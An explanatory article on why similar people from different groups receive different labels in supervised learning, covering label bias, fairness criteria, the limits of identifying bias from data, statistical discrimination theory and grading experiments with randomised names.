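# When similar people from different groups receive different labels: causes, evidence and consequences for fairness in supervised learning

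## What it means to label similar people differently

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer derives a rule for prediction from past cases, each with a recorded outcome called its label. Lenders use such rules to estimate who will repay a loan, and employers use them to sort applications. Fairness comes into question when two people look alike in the data but belong to different groups, such as sexes, races or castes, and have different labels. A rule that fits the old labels well tends to repeat the difference when it is applied to new people from those groups.

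### From past cases to predictions

Suppose a company has kept its job applications for many years. For each one, a manager read the file, met the applicant and wrote down "suitable" or "not suitable". The company now wants a program that sorts new applications. The facts it holds about each applicant, such as a test score, years of experience and schooling, are the *features*, x. The applicant's *group*, A, is a socially or legally significant category. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey et al., 2018), a paper on an open-source toolkit for measuring bias, gives race, gender, caste and religion as examples. The *true label*, Y, is 1 if the applicant would do the job well and 0 if not. The company wants to know Y, but its files hold the manager's verdict instead, which is the *recorded label*, L. Nobody can check whether the two agree for the applicants whom the managers turned away, since they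 never did the job.

Training starts from pairs of features and recorded labels. A learning algorithm searches for the scoring rule whose scores are closest to the labels. The method of least squares, for instance, minimizes the sum of the squared differences between score and label. With unlimited data, as the textbook chapter *Classification* explains, the best score would come from a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the share of past cases with a positive label. If managers approved 75 percent of past applicants with a high test score, a new applicant with a high test score gets a score of 0.75. Predicting "suitable" whenever the score exceeds one half yields the *Bayes optimal classifier*, which makes the fewest errors of any rule using those features. Real data never cover every combination, so practical algorithms have to approximate the table.

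An "error" in this account is any departure from the label in the data, and the labels in the company's table are managers' verdicts. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, "The computer necessarily takes its training examples as ground truth." They explained that if an employer has rated disabled workers below colleagues who performed no better, a computer cannot detect this from the ratings alone.

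Removing group membership from the data is a weak remedy. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges. A model trained on those decisions can give graduates of these colleges lower scores without receiving any applicant's sex or race. With enough features, a model can infer a person's group quite accurately, even if each feature is only slightly related to the group.

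### The conditional label gap and the base rate

The *conditional label gap* is the difference between groups in the rate of positive labels among people with the same features:

P(L = 1 | x, A = a) − P(L = 1 | x, A = b)

The vertical bar means "among those with". At a high test score, the gap is the share of high scorers in group a whom managers marked suitable, minus the corresponding share in group b. Because the gap compares rates, one pair of applicants with equal scores and different labels is not enough to establish it. Such pairs can occur even within one group. If managers mark 75 percent of a group's high scorers suitable, they mark the other 25 percent unsuitable.

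The *base rate* is the share of a whole group that has the positive label, P(L = 1 | A = a). It is an average of the conditional rates, weighted by how common each combination of features is in the group. Two groups can therefore have different base rates because their features differ, because managers label the same features differently, or both. Two invented cases distinguish these causes. Their only feature is a test score, which is either high or low.

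| Case | Group | High scorers | Of these, labelled positive | Low scorers | Of these, labelled positive | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal scores | a | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 5 (25%) | 65% |
| Unequal scores | b | 40 | 30 (75%) | 60 | 15 (25%) | 45% |
| Unequal labels | a | 100 | 75 (75%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | 50% |
| Unequal labels | b | 100 | 55 (55%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | 40% |

In the case of unequal scores, the base rates differ by 20 points because group b had fewer high scorers, but the conditional label gap is zero at both scores because managers treated equal scores equally. In the case of unequal labels, the base rates differ by only 10 points, but the gap among high scorers is 20 points. An auditor who compared only base rates would wrongly conclude that similar people were treated more differently in the first case. Conditional label gaps can also exist when base rates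 are equal. If managers in the second case had also approved 45 percent of group b's low scorers, both groups would have a base rate of 50 percent, with a 20-point gap against b among high scorers and a 20-point gap in its favour among low scorers.

Researchers on discrimination have a standard way to split a difference in base rates into explained and unexplained parts. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) describes the "unexplained difference" as the overall difference in positive rates minus the part that legitimate characteristics account for. In its example, education partly explains a gap in acceptance rates between natives and immigrants. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives a formula for the explained part. For each value of the legitimate characteristic, it takes the difference between the groups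 in how common that value is, multiplies it by the average of the two groups' positive rates at that value, and adds up the results. For unequal scores this gives (0.80 − 0.40) × 0.75 + (0.20 − 0.60) × 0.25 = 0.20, so the scores explain the whole difference. For unequal labels it gives zero, so all 10 points remain unexplained. The gap is 20 points among high scorers but 10 overall, because low scorers make up half of each group and show no gap. Because the measure is a sum, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

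The size of the gap depends on which features go into x, and people dispute which features should make two people count as similar. *Bias Mitigation Methods* accepts working hours as a possible explanation of a salary difference between men and women, but rules out whether the records list someone as a husband or a wife. *Classification* gives the example of an employer who discriminates by demanding more schooling than the job needs. Comparing only people with equal schooling would then hide the discrimination from an auditor.

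Some influential theory assumes that the conditional gap is zero. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) assume that people with the same features have the same probability of a positive label whichever group they belong to, while the groups differ in how common each set of features is. This is the case of unequal scores. They note that the assumption loses no generality, because people can always be described in enough detail that no one in one group has exactly the same features as anyone in the other. There is then no one to compare across groups, so the conditional gap is defined only relative to a description under which the groups overlap.

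Published figures for real datasets are mostly base rates, which do not show whether similar people received different labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates base rates for several datasets that fairness researchers use heavily. In Adult, drawn from census records, 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women have the positive label, an income above $50,000. In German, a credit dataset, 73 percent of people over 25 and 58 percent of younger people are labelled good risks. In COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, 61 percent of white and 48 percent of African-American defendants have the label "no reoffence".

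A conditional gap is also distinct from *label bias*, which means that recorded labels depart from true labels in a way that depends on group. Ceccon and colleagues express its strength as a flip rate, the share of truly positive people in the disadvantaged group whose label has become negative:

P(L = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

A gap in labels between groups can have several causes, and the data alone can't distinguish them. In the case of unequal labels, suppose that 75 of group b's 100 high scorers were suitable. The managers then wrongly rejected 20 of them, or about 27 percent. If only 55 were suitable, the table would be the same, but the managers may have made no mistakes. Label bias can also occur without a gap. If 90 percent of b's high scorers were suitable but managers approved 75 percent in both groups, the equal approval rates would hide the bias.

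### Criteria for fair predictions

The comparison so far has been between labels, but fairness criteria apply to a model's predictions, and only some of them also use labels.

*Individual fairness* is the requirement that people who are similar for the task receive similar predictions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it a formula. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between two people, that is, how much they differ for the purpose at hand. Let M(x) be the model's prediction for a person, expressed as probabilities of each outcome, and let D measure how far apart two such predictions are. Then for every pair of people:

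D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

The distance between two people's predictions, D, must not exceed the distance between the people, d. For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between their probabilities of "yes". If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 percent chance of selection, the other's chance must lie between 60 and 80 percent. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a hiring example in which part of d is the difference in two applicants' job experience, divided by the largest such difference in the dataset.

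This formula contains no labels. A model that gives everyone the same probability satisfies it, so Dwork and colleagues have the model minimise a loss, a measure of how badly its decisions serve their purpose, subject to the formula. Recorded labels can enter through the loss, or through d if somebody constructs the distance from past decisions. Dwork and colleagues say that d should ideally express the truth about who is similar or, where nobody knows the truth, society's best available approximation, open to public debate.

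Group fairness criteria compare rates between groups. Write Ŷ for the model's yes-or-no prediction and S for its score.

- *Demographic parity* means equal rates of positive predictions across groups: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).
- *Equal opportunity* means equal rates of positive predictions among people whose label is positive: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b).
- *Equalized odds* adds the same condition for people whose label is negative: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b) for both y = 1 and y = 0.
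- *Calibration within groups* means that among people given a score of s, a share s has the positive label in every group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every group a.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds, partly because demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ. Applying the rule "select everyone with a high score" to the two invented cases shows how the criteria behave when an auditor uses the recorded label as Y.

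| Rate of positive predictions | Unequal scores, a | Unequal scores, b | Unequal labels, a | Unequal labels, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the whole group | 80% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Among people labelled positive | 92% | 67% | 75% | 69% |
| Among people labelled negative | 57% | 18% | 25% | 38% |

With unequal scores, the rule fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, although the managers and the rule both treated similar applicants alike. The rule is based on scores of 0.75 and 0.25, which are calibrated in both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version of this conflict. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot also give both groups the same average score among positives and the same average among negatives.

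Measured against the unequal labels, the rule satisfies demographic parity but fails equalized odds. Suppose again that 75 of group b's high scorers were truly suitable and that the low scorers' labels were correct. Measured against the true labels, 75 percent of high scorers and 25 percent of low scorers are suitable in both groups, so the same predictions pass every test. By contrast, a score that uses the group gives b's high scorers 0.55, which is perfectly calibrated to the managers' verdicts but 20 percentage points below the share who were truly suitable.

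Equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration all use a label, in practice usually the recorded one, while demographic parity uses none. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), a team at Facebook, observed in *Fairness On The Ground* that researchers writing about such measures commonly acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. Hardt and colleagues themselves warned that the measurement of the target might be "unreliable or biased". In a simulated lending example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that enforcing fairness constraints that depend on a biased label failed regardless of how the simulation introduced the bias.

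Measuring a model against biased labels can even make the gap between groups appear to shrink when it is growing. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), researchers deliberately corrupted image labels, kept the clean ones, and measured how well a model's outlines overlapped with each. When they raised the corruption level from 50 to 75 percent on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the gap between groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 points against the corrupted labels but grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points against the clean ones. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect".

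Clean labels are seldom available, so studies of whether labellers treat similar people differently need other ways to establish similarity too. A researcher can make applicants identical by design, writing one application and changing only the name at the top. If the applications differ, the researcher can randomly assign a group to each one, which makes the two sets alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. When labels already exist, a researcher can match people on an independent measurement, such as a later test of skill, but the match is only as good as the measurement's *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects the quality measured rather than chance error. Occasionally the true label is known. A *dual-label dataset* holds both a biased human label and a better measure of the truth for the same people, so "similar" can mean having the same true label.

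## Four causes that the data alone cannot tell apart

Similar people in different groups can have different labels because a labeller judged the groups differently, because the features leave something out, because the features contain chance error and the groups have different averages, or because the same features are associated with different outcomes in different groups. Only biased labelling requires any label to be wrong. An auditor with a table of features, groups and recorded labels can measure the gap in labels, but often can't tell which cause produced it.

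### How each cause produces a gap

A recorded label depends both on the person and on whoever or whatever did the labelling. Among people in group g with features x, the rate of positive labels is

P(L = 1 | x, A = g) = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

Here p is the share of these people whose true label is positive, f is the share of true positives recorded as negative, and h is the share of true negatives recorded as positive. All three can vary with x and the group. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) writes the recorded label more compactly as Y + B, the true label plus a perturbation. The conditional label gap is then the gap in Y plus the gap in B, and the data show only the sum.

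*Biased labelling* means that f or h differs between groups. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProbLog4Fairness* that if there are two groups and the error rates don't vary with x, four numbers describe the bias completely, namely f and h for each group. The labeller need not be a person. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) give the example of pulse oximeters, which missed low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. A label can also accurately record the wrong thing, as when a grade average is used to measure success at college. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish label bias from data alone, because a label is biased only relative to what it was supposed to capture.

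An *attribute missing from x* produces a gap even if the labeller treats everyone alike. Suppose managers judge applicants on a test score x and an interview u, but the files keep only the score. Then

P(L = 1 | x, A = g) = Σ P(L = 1 | x, u) × P(u | x, A = g)

where the sum runs over the possible interview results. The first factor is the same for both groups. The second is not if, among people with equal scores, one group interviewed better. Whether such a gap is innocent depends on u. It could be skill at the job, or it could be having gone to the manager's old school.

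A *real difference in how x relates to the outcome* leaves a gap even when the features are accurate and the labels correct. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), a paper on medical imaging, gives the example of breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, so the same feature of a scan can mean something different in each sex. Records can also measure groups differently. Adriaensen and colleagues mention "days worked in the past three years" as a measure of job stability, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. Such a woman may be more likely to stay in a job than a man with the same number of days worked.

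### Chance error and the regression formula

*Chance error in x* needs a derivation because it is not obvious that random errors, equally large in both groups, could put one group at a disadvantage. The derivation comes from statistical discrimination theory, a branch of economics about employers who judge workers from imperfect information. Edmund Phelps published the basic model in 1972, and *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) restated it and disputed its implications.

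Let q be a worker's ability and x the score on a test:

x = q + e

The error e averages zero and has no relation to ability. In a group whose average ability is m, scores therefore also average m. An employer sees x and wants the best estimate of q. The slope of the regression line that predicts q from x is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of x. Because e is unrelated to q, the covariance is just the variance of q, so the slope is

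r = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e))

This is the test's reliability. A regression line passes through the point where both variables are at their averages, which here is (m, m), so

E(q | x) = m + r(x − m) = rx + (1 − r)m

Expected ability equals reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group mean. If ability and error are both normally distributed, this is exactly the average ability of group members with that score. Otherwise, it is the best straight-line approximation to that average.

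Take a test with reliability 0.8 and two groups whose average abilities are 60 and 50. One person from each group scores 70.

- Group a: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68
- Group b: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66

A score of 70 is further above average in group b, so good luck on the day probably played a larger part in it. Luck accounts for 2 points of the score on average in group a and 4 in group b. When the test is equally reliable in both groups, the gap at any given score is

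(1 − r) × (mean of a − mean of b)

which here is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. With a perfect measure, r is 1 and the gap vanishes. With a worthless one, r is 0 and the employer can do no better than guess each group's average, 10 points apart.

A yes-or-no label can magnify this two-point difference. Suppose the true label is positive for anyone with an ability of at least 67, and that ability has a standard deviation of 10 within each group. Among people who score 70, ability varies around its expected value for that group and score with a standard deviation of about 4.5. About 59 percent of those who score 70 in group a reach the threshold, compared with about 41 percent in group b. The conditional label gap is therefore 18 percentage points, even though every label is correct.

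The difference remains when we compare people of equal ability. Workers whose true ability is 70 score 70 on average in both groups, so the formula predicts an average of 68 for those in a and 66 for those in b. Aigner and Cain called it an apparent paradox that members of the lower-scoring group receive lower predictions at every level of ability, even though each group's average prediction equals its average ability.

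They nevertheless denied that paying workers according to such predictions was economic discrimination, which they understood as pay out of line with productivity. They argued that equal pay for equal scores would underpay the group with the higher average. They accepted that the difference in averages might come from discrimination before people reach the labour market, for instance in schooling, and that paying by expected productivity was not necessarily good social policy. The dispute is about whether people should count as similar when their scores match or when their expected abilities do, which can't be determined from the formula.

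Unequal reliability can create gaps even if the groups have the same average. If both groups average 60, but reliability is 0.8 in group a and 0.5 in group b, two people who score 80 have expected abilities of 76 and 70. Two people who score 40 have expected abilities of 44 and 50, so the gap reverses below the average. The gaps cancel out over the whole range of scores, but not if an employer hires only from the top. Aigner and Cain used this case to show how a group with equal ability could end up with lower average pay without any employer being racially biased, though they doubted that such models explained most discrimination in the labour market.

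The formula describes what a well-informed employer would expect. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) reports that Aigner and Cain thought competition would weed out employers with mistaken beliefs about group averages, and that most later work also assumed accurate beliefs. More recent research, it says, gives misperception a larger role. Suppose a manager believes that group b averages 40, when the truth is 50. The manager expects a member of group b who scored 70 to have an ability of 64 instead of 66, and the gap between the groups doubles from 2 points to 4. Half of that gap reflects a real difference in expected ability, and half reflects the manager's error. A manager with accurate beliefs who dislikes group b and marks its members down by 2 points would produce the same ratings at that score.

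### One gap, several explanations

Suppose that, among people with the same features, 50 percent of group a and 40 percent of group b have positive labels. At least four causes could explain this difference.

| Explanation | True rate in a | True rate in b | Where b's 40% comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased labelling | 50% | 50% | A fifth of b's true positives have negative labels: 50% × 0.8 |
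| Real difference | 50% | 40% | The labels are correct |
| Missing attribute | 50% | 40% | A hidden trait, held by 40% of b: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% |
| Chance error | 50% | 40% | The groups' average abilities differ by about 5.7 points |

In the missing-attribute account, 70 percent of people with the attribute and 20 percent of people without it are positive, regardless of group. In group a, 60 percent have the attribute, so 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50% are positive. In the chance-error account, the reliability and spread of ability are the same as before, and the threshold is set so that half of the people in group a with this score reach it.

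The right prediction depends on the cause. If the labels are biased, a person in group b should get a score of 0.5. If there is a real difference between the groups, the accurate score is 0.4. If there is a hidden trait, each person's best score is either 0.7 or 0.2, and the company should find out who has the trait. If the cause is chance error, 0.4 is accurate for now, but a better test would bring the groups' rates at a given test score closer together.

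The table doesn't list every possibility. Any true rate p in group b fits the data if labellers reject a share f of its true positives such that p(1 − f) = 0.4. For example, if 80 percent of b's members were truly positive and labellers rejected half of those, group b would be much better qualified than group a despite its lower rate of positive labels. A larger dataset would make the figures of 50 and 40 percent more precise, but it wouldn't rule out any of these explanations.

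The boundaries between the causes also depend partly on how we describe them. Chance error is a special case of a missing attribute, because ability is an attribute missing from x. A real difference between groups, such as the one in breast tissue, becomes a missing attribute once someone works out how to measure it. The names are still useful because they suggest different next steps: repeating the test, recording the trait, or fitting a separate rule for each group.

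Jones and colleagues built their paper on medical imaging around pairs of cases whose causal structures, they say, observational data alone cannot distinguish. In one pair, age is associated with Alzheimer's disease in a set of brain scans, and race is associated with biopsy results in a set of skin images. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's, so a model should use it. The link with race arises because patients enter the dataset only if they can get to a dermatology clinic, and access differs by race. A model that learned that link would over- or underdiagnose some groups elsewhere. A remedy that suits one case would do harm in the other. For example, training a model to ignore age would make it worse at predicting Alzheimer's.

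*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) extends the point to any training dataset. One can construct opposing causal models that fit the data equally well, and the same method of bias correction can be right under one and wrong under another. Every such method therefore rests on assumptions about how the data arose, including ethical ones about which influences a model should keep. Holding back part of the data for testing doesn't help, because the test labels share any distortion in the training labels. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, criticized a study for randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets to examine AI models that miss disease more often in some groups. They thought it plausible that the groups differed simultaneously in age, in how common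 each disease was and in how often doctors mislabelled them.

### Why a model cannot learn the bias and the truth together

An engineer might hope to let an algorithm estimate both things from the same data, namely how often people are truly positive and how often labellers miss them. Researchers have studied this most closely in *positive-unlabelled learning*, where a positive label is always right but a missing one may mean anything. Medical records are the usual example. Someone with a diagnosis of diabetes has it, but many people without a diagnosis have it too. In the notation above h is zero, and

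P(L = 1 | x) = p(x) × e(x)

where e(x) = 1 − f(x) is the chance that a true positive gets a positive label. The literature calls it the propensity score; "labelling rate" is plainer. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call the problem ill-defined, because a low true rate and a low labelling rate explain a missing label equally well.

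Their algorithm starts with a guess at p and e, uses it to estimate how many people without a positive label are truly positive, re-estimates p and e from the completed data, and repeats. For example, group b might contain 100 people, 40 of whom have a positive label. If the algorithm starts from a true rate of 50 percent and a labelling rate of 80 percent, it estimates that 10 of the other 60 are hidden positives. That makes 50 positives, 40 of them labelled, so the new estimates are again 50 percent and 80 percent. If it starts from 80 percent and 50 percent, it estimates 40 hidden positives and returns the same rates. If it starts from 40 percent and 100 percent, it estimates no hidden positives, which would mean that all the labels were correct. The algorithm returns each guess unchanged because the fit to the data depends only on the product of the two rates, which is 0.4 in all three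 cases.

Bekker and Davis knew that a model with no labelling bias fits the data perfectly. To avoid that solution, their full algorithm lowers the estimated labelling rates slightly in each round. This helped in their experiments, but the preference is built into the method, so the algorithm would also find hidden positives in a dataset that had none. Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2022), in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, object that infinitely many labelling rates far from the true ones also explain the data perfectly, so it is unclear when the algorithm's answer is meaningful. Adriaensen and colleagues had the same problem with a system that places an explicit model of the bias on top of a neural network. If the system learns the error rates jointly with the classifier, more than one model has the lowest loss, and some of these may be biased.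 They therefore took the error rates from knowledge of the field or from a small set of people with both biased and unbiased labels, instead of learning them jointly.

### Assumptions that yield a single answer

Extra assumptions can single out one explanation, and much of the formal literature is about which assumptions are enough. Different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions from the same data.

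Positive-unlabelled learning most commonly assumes that every true positive has the same chance, c, of a positive label. The true rate is then the label rate divided by c. If c is 0.8, the rates of 50 and 40 percent become 62.5 and 50 percent. But this assumption makes c the same for both groups, so it rules out the bias that a fairness auditor wants to find.

Another approach is to look for people who are certain to be positive. If some applicants in group b have credentials that make them certain to be suitable, and managers approved 80 percent of them, the labelling rate for those applicants is 80 percent. If the same rate holds for the rest of the group, and 40 percent of the group have positive labels, the true rate is 50 percent. Bekker and Davis give the example of web pages with a "buy" button, which are certain to be commercial. Their approach works if labelling depends only on a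 known set of attributes and there are some certain cases for every combination of those attributes. If group membership affects labelling, an auditor needs such cases in each group. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) lists weaker versions of this condition that are enough when the labelling rate is constant. Gerych and colleagues proved that these versions are not enough when the labelling rate can vary freely with the features.

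Gerych and colleagues found that a freely varying labelling rate can be recovered if the features fully determine the true label, as the pixels of a picture determine whether it contains a dog. Everyone with the same features then has the same true label, so if any of them is labelled positive, all of them must be truly positive, and the share labelled positive is the labelling rate. In the example of 50 and 40 percent, this implies that everyone in both groups is truly positive, and that labellers missed half of group a and 60 percent of group b. The assumption is reasonable for pictures of dogs but clearly false for job applicants described by a few columns of data, and a user could not detect the problem from the labels alone.

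Assuming a shape for the curves can also help separate the true rate from the labelling rate. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) assume that each rate follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in statistics, with different parameters. They show that the data then determine the parameters. However, the two rates have the same product in either order, so other information is needed to tell which curve is which. If the real curves have another shape, the method still returns an answer, which may be wrong.

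*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. From these assumptions, the method derives weights for the training examples that undo the bias. If everyone in the two groups had the features in the example, demographic parity would require equal true rates, so the method would count the entire 10-point gap as bias, even if the real rate in group b were 40 percent.

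When labels can be wrong in both directions, there are more error rates to estimate. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) again relies on prototypes, cases that clearly belong to one class, and selects the "cleanest" true rates consistent with the data. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) lets error rates differ between groups, but its basic method requires the user to supply those rates.

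An auditor who doesn't want to rely on any of these assumptions can calculate how much labelling bias would change the conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) applies this method, called sensitivity analysis, to criminal records, where differences in policing may explain why arrests for drug crimes don't match drug use among Black and white people. In the example, if group a's labels are right and nobody in group b has a wrong positive label, labellers must have missed 20 percent of b's true positives to account for the whole gap. If the auditor is confident that labellers missed no more than 10 percent, the true rate in b is at most 0.40 / 0.90, or about 44 percent, and at least 5 percentage points of the gap have some other cause.

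### Information from outside the dataset

A *sample of true labels* is the most direct evidence of label bias, and a small sample can be enough if the auditor chooses it well. If labellers missed a fifth of b's true positives, 10 of every 60 people in b with a negative label are really positive, so checking 50 people with negative labels in b at random would almost certainly find at least one error. If the labels are correct, the check would find none. The difficulty is usually in getting the true labels. A hospital can recall patients for a better test, but a company has to hire some rejected applicants to learn how they would have performed. True labels also can't separate the other three causes, which all imply a true rate of 40 percent in b. Separating those requires recording the missing attribute or measuring the existing one better.

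A *second measurement* addresses chance error. If people take two versions of a test whose errors are independent and equally large, their scores correlate only because both reflect ability, and the correlation equals the test's reliability. The regression formula then gives the gap in ability at equal scores that chance error alone would produce. With a reliability of 0.8 and group averages 10 points apart, that gap is 2 points. If managers' estimates of ability differ by 5 points at equal scores, the other 3 points need another explanation. Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2025) refine this calculation for teachers' recommendations in the Netherlands in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*

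Collecting several labels for each case can reveal errors that a single label cannot. *InstanT* (2023) gives a theorem that three informative labels per case, drawn independently, are necessary and sufficient to identify the labelling error rates. Suppose half the people in group b are truly suitable, and three managers judge everyone in the group independently. Each manager misses a fifth of the suitable people and makes no other mistakes. Each will then accept 40 percent of the group, and 24 percent of the group will get mixed verdicts. If the true rate were 40 percent and the managers made no mistakes, they would always agree. But if a shared prejudice leads all three to reject the same people, their verdicts will agree perfectly and look like accurate labels. Li and colleagues make this criticism of methods that pool several labellers, because most of these methods assume random errors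 and so exclude biases that a whole society shares.

*Knowledge of the labelling process* can give the labelling rate directly. Bekker and Davis mention a hospital with a protocol for deciding whom to test. If the protocol sends 80 percent of ill patients in group b for a test that never misses the disease, and 40 percent of the group are diagnosed, the true rate of illness in the group is 50 percent. Such knowledge is harder to get when the labels are personal judgements and the labellers may not know their own error rates.

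*Random assignment* of a group to each file makes the two groups' files alike on average, so any systematic difference in labels comes from the labellers' response to the group. This does not reveal why they responded. They may have disliked the group, applied the regression formula with accurate averages, or applied it with false ones. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, reviewed the empirical economics literature on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7 percent of papers considered inaccurate beliefs, although most discussed both prejudice and statistical discrimination. The effects of false beliefs can be mistaken for either of these, or for a combination of the two. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to find out what the labellers believe about each group and compare it with the facts.

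## Experiments that show human labellers the same case with a different group attached

If a teacher marks an exam with an upper-caste name on its cover, nobody can observe the mark that the teacher would have given the same exam under a lower-caste name. An experimenter can get round this by copying the exam, attaching names at random and comparing averages. Write L(x, a) for the label a case receives when labellers believe it comes from group a, and L(x, b) for the label the same case would have received under group b. The effect of the group is the average, over all cases, of

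L(x, a) − L(x, b)

Each labeller usually labels a case with only one of the two groups attached. That group is chosen at random, so the average label under each group is an unbiased estimate of the average label that all the cases would have received under that group.

In these experiments, x includes everything on the page, whether or not anyone recorded it. The same essay is equally well written whichever name is attached, so no missing attribute can explain a difference in labels, and nobody has to decide which features make two people similar.

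### Exams and essays under different names

Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, ran such an experiment through an exam competition in an Indian city. The 69 children who took part were aged 7 to 14, and the prizes were worth more than half their parents' typical monthly earnings. The exam covered mathematics, language and art. The researchers removed the children's details, photocopied the exams and gave each copy a cover sheet with a randomly chosen name, sex, age and caste. 120 local teachers marked 25 copies each, so about 43 teachers marked each exam. The teachers copied the cover details onto a mark sheet, which made the details hard to overlook, and they knew that their marks would decide who won.

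Copies with a lower caste on the cover, meaning any caste below Brahmin, received marks 0.03 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, depending on what else the analysis held constant. The larger figure is about 1.5 percentage points of the exam score. The sex and age on the cover made no difference. Children who were actually from lower castes scored 0.41 standard deviations below the others, and a member of the research staff who marked the exams without names found a similar gap. Attributing the whole gap to the teachers would therefore overstate their effect about fivefold.

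The effect of such a shift on labels depends on the cutoff for a positive label. Suppose that marks follow a normal distribution and that a lower-caste name lowers them by 0.08 standard deviations. If half of all exams would pass under a Brahmin name, 46.8 percent would pass under a lower-caste name. If 10 percent would earn a scholarship under a Brahmin name, 8.7 percent would earn one under a lower-caste name. The gap is smaller in percentage points at the scholarship cutoff, but the flip rate is higher, because the group loses 13 percent of its deserved positive labels there, compared with about 6 percent at the pass mark.

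Hanna and Linden also shuffled the exams in each packet, so they could see when the gap arose. It was present among the first exams and faded as teachers worked through the packet. They concluded that this looked like statistical discrimination. Teachers who don't yet know how much partial credit to give may use caste as a clue to where a child belongs in the ranking, and stop once they have graded enough exams to have a standard. A dislike of lower castes should not wear off over 25 exams. Hanna and Linden inferred this from the timing of the gap, though, and did not measure what teachers believed. The gap might also have faded because tired teachers paid less attention to the cover.

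European researchers have run similar experiments with migrants' names. Sprietsma (2012), in *Discrimination in grading*, sent the same ten essays by fourth-graders to 88 primary school teachers in Germany and varied whether the writer's first name was German or Turkish. Every essay was about the writer's best friend, whose name had the same origin as the writer's and appeared about three times. Turkish names lowered the grade by 0.11 points on a six-point scale, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Van Ewijk (2010), in *Same Work, Lower Grade?*, gave 113 Dutch teachers ten essays with names typical of Dutch, Turkish or Moroccan children and found no difference in grades.

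These two results are closer than they seem. The German estimate has a standard error of 0.04, so it is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.19 points, and a study of this size could easily miss a gap at the lower end. Sprietsma attributed the German gap to about 14 percent of the teachers, who gave essays with Turkish names lower grades at the 10 percent significance level. But each teacher graded only ten essays, and no teacher gave Turkish names significantly lower grades at the 5 percent level. Such data make it hard to tell whether a few teachers were strongly biased or many were slightly biased.

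*How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* (Quinn, 2021, in the magazine Education Next) describes an experiment that tested whether clearer criteria reduce bias. In it, 1,549 American teachers read a short piece about a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The boy's brother was called Dashawn in one version, to suggest a Black family, and Connor in the other, to suggest a white one. Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from far below to far above grade level. Of those who read the Connor version, 35.3 percent rated it at grade level or higher, compared with 30.6 percent of those who read the Dashawn version. The same teachers then used a four-point rubric that covered only how well the writer recounted an event. On this rubric, 37.0 percent of the Connor readers and 36.4 percent of the Dashawn readers gave one of the top two ratings.

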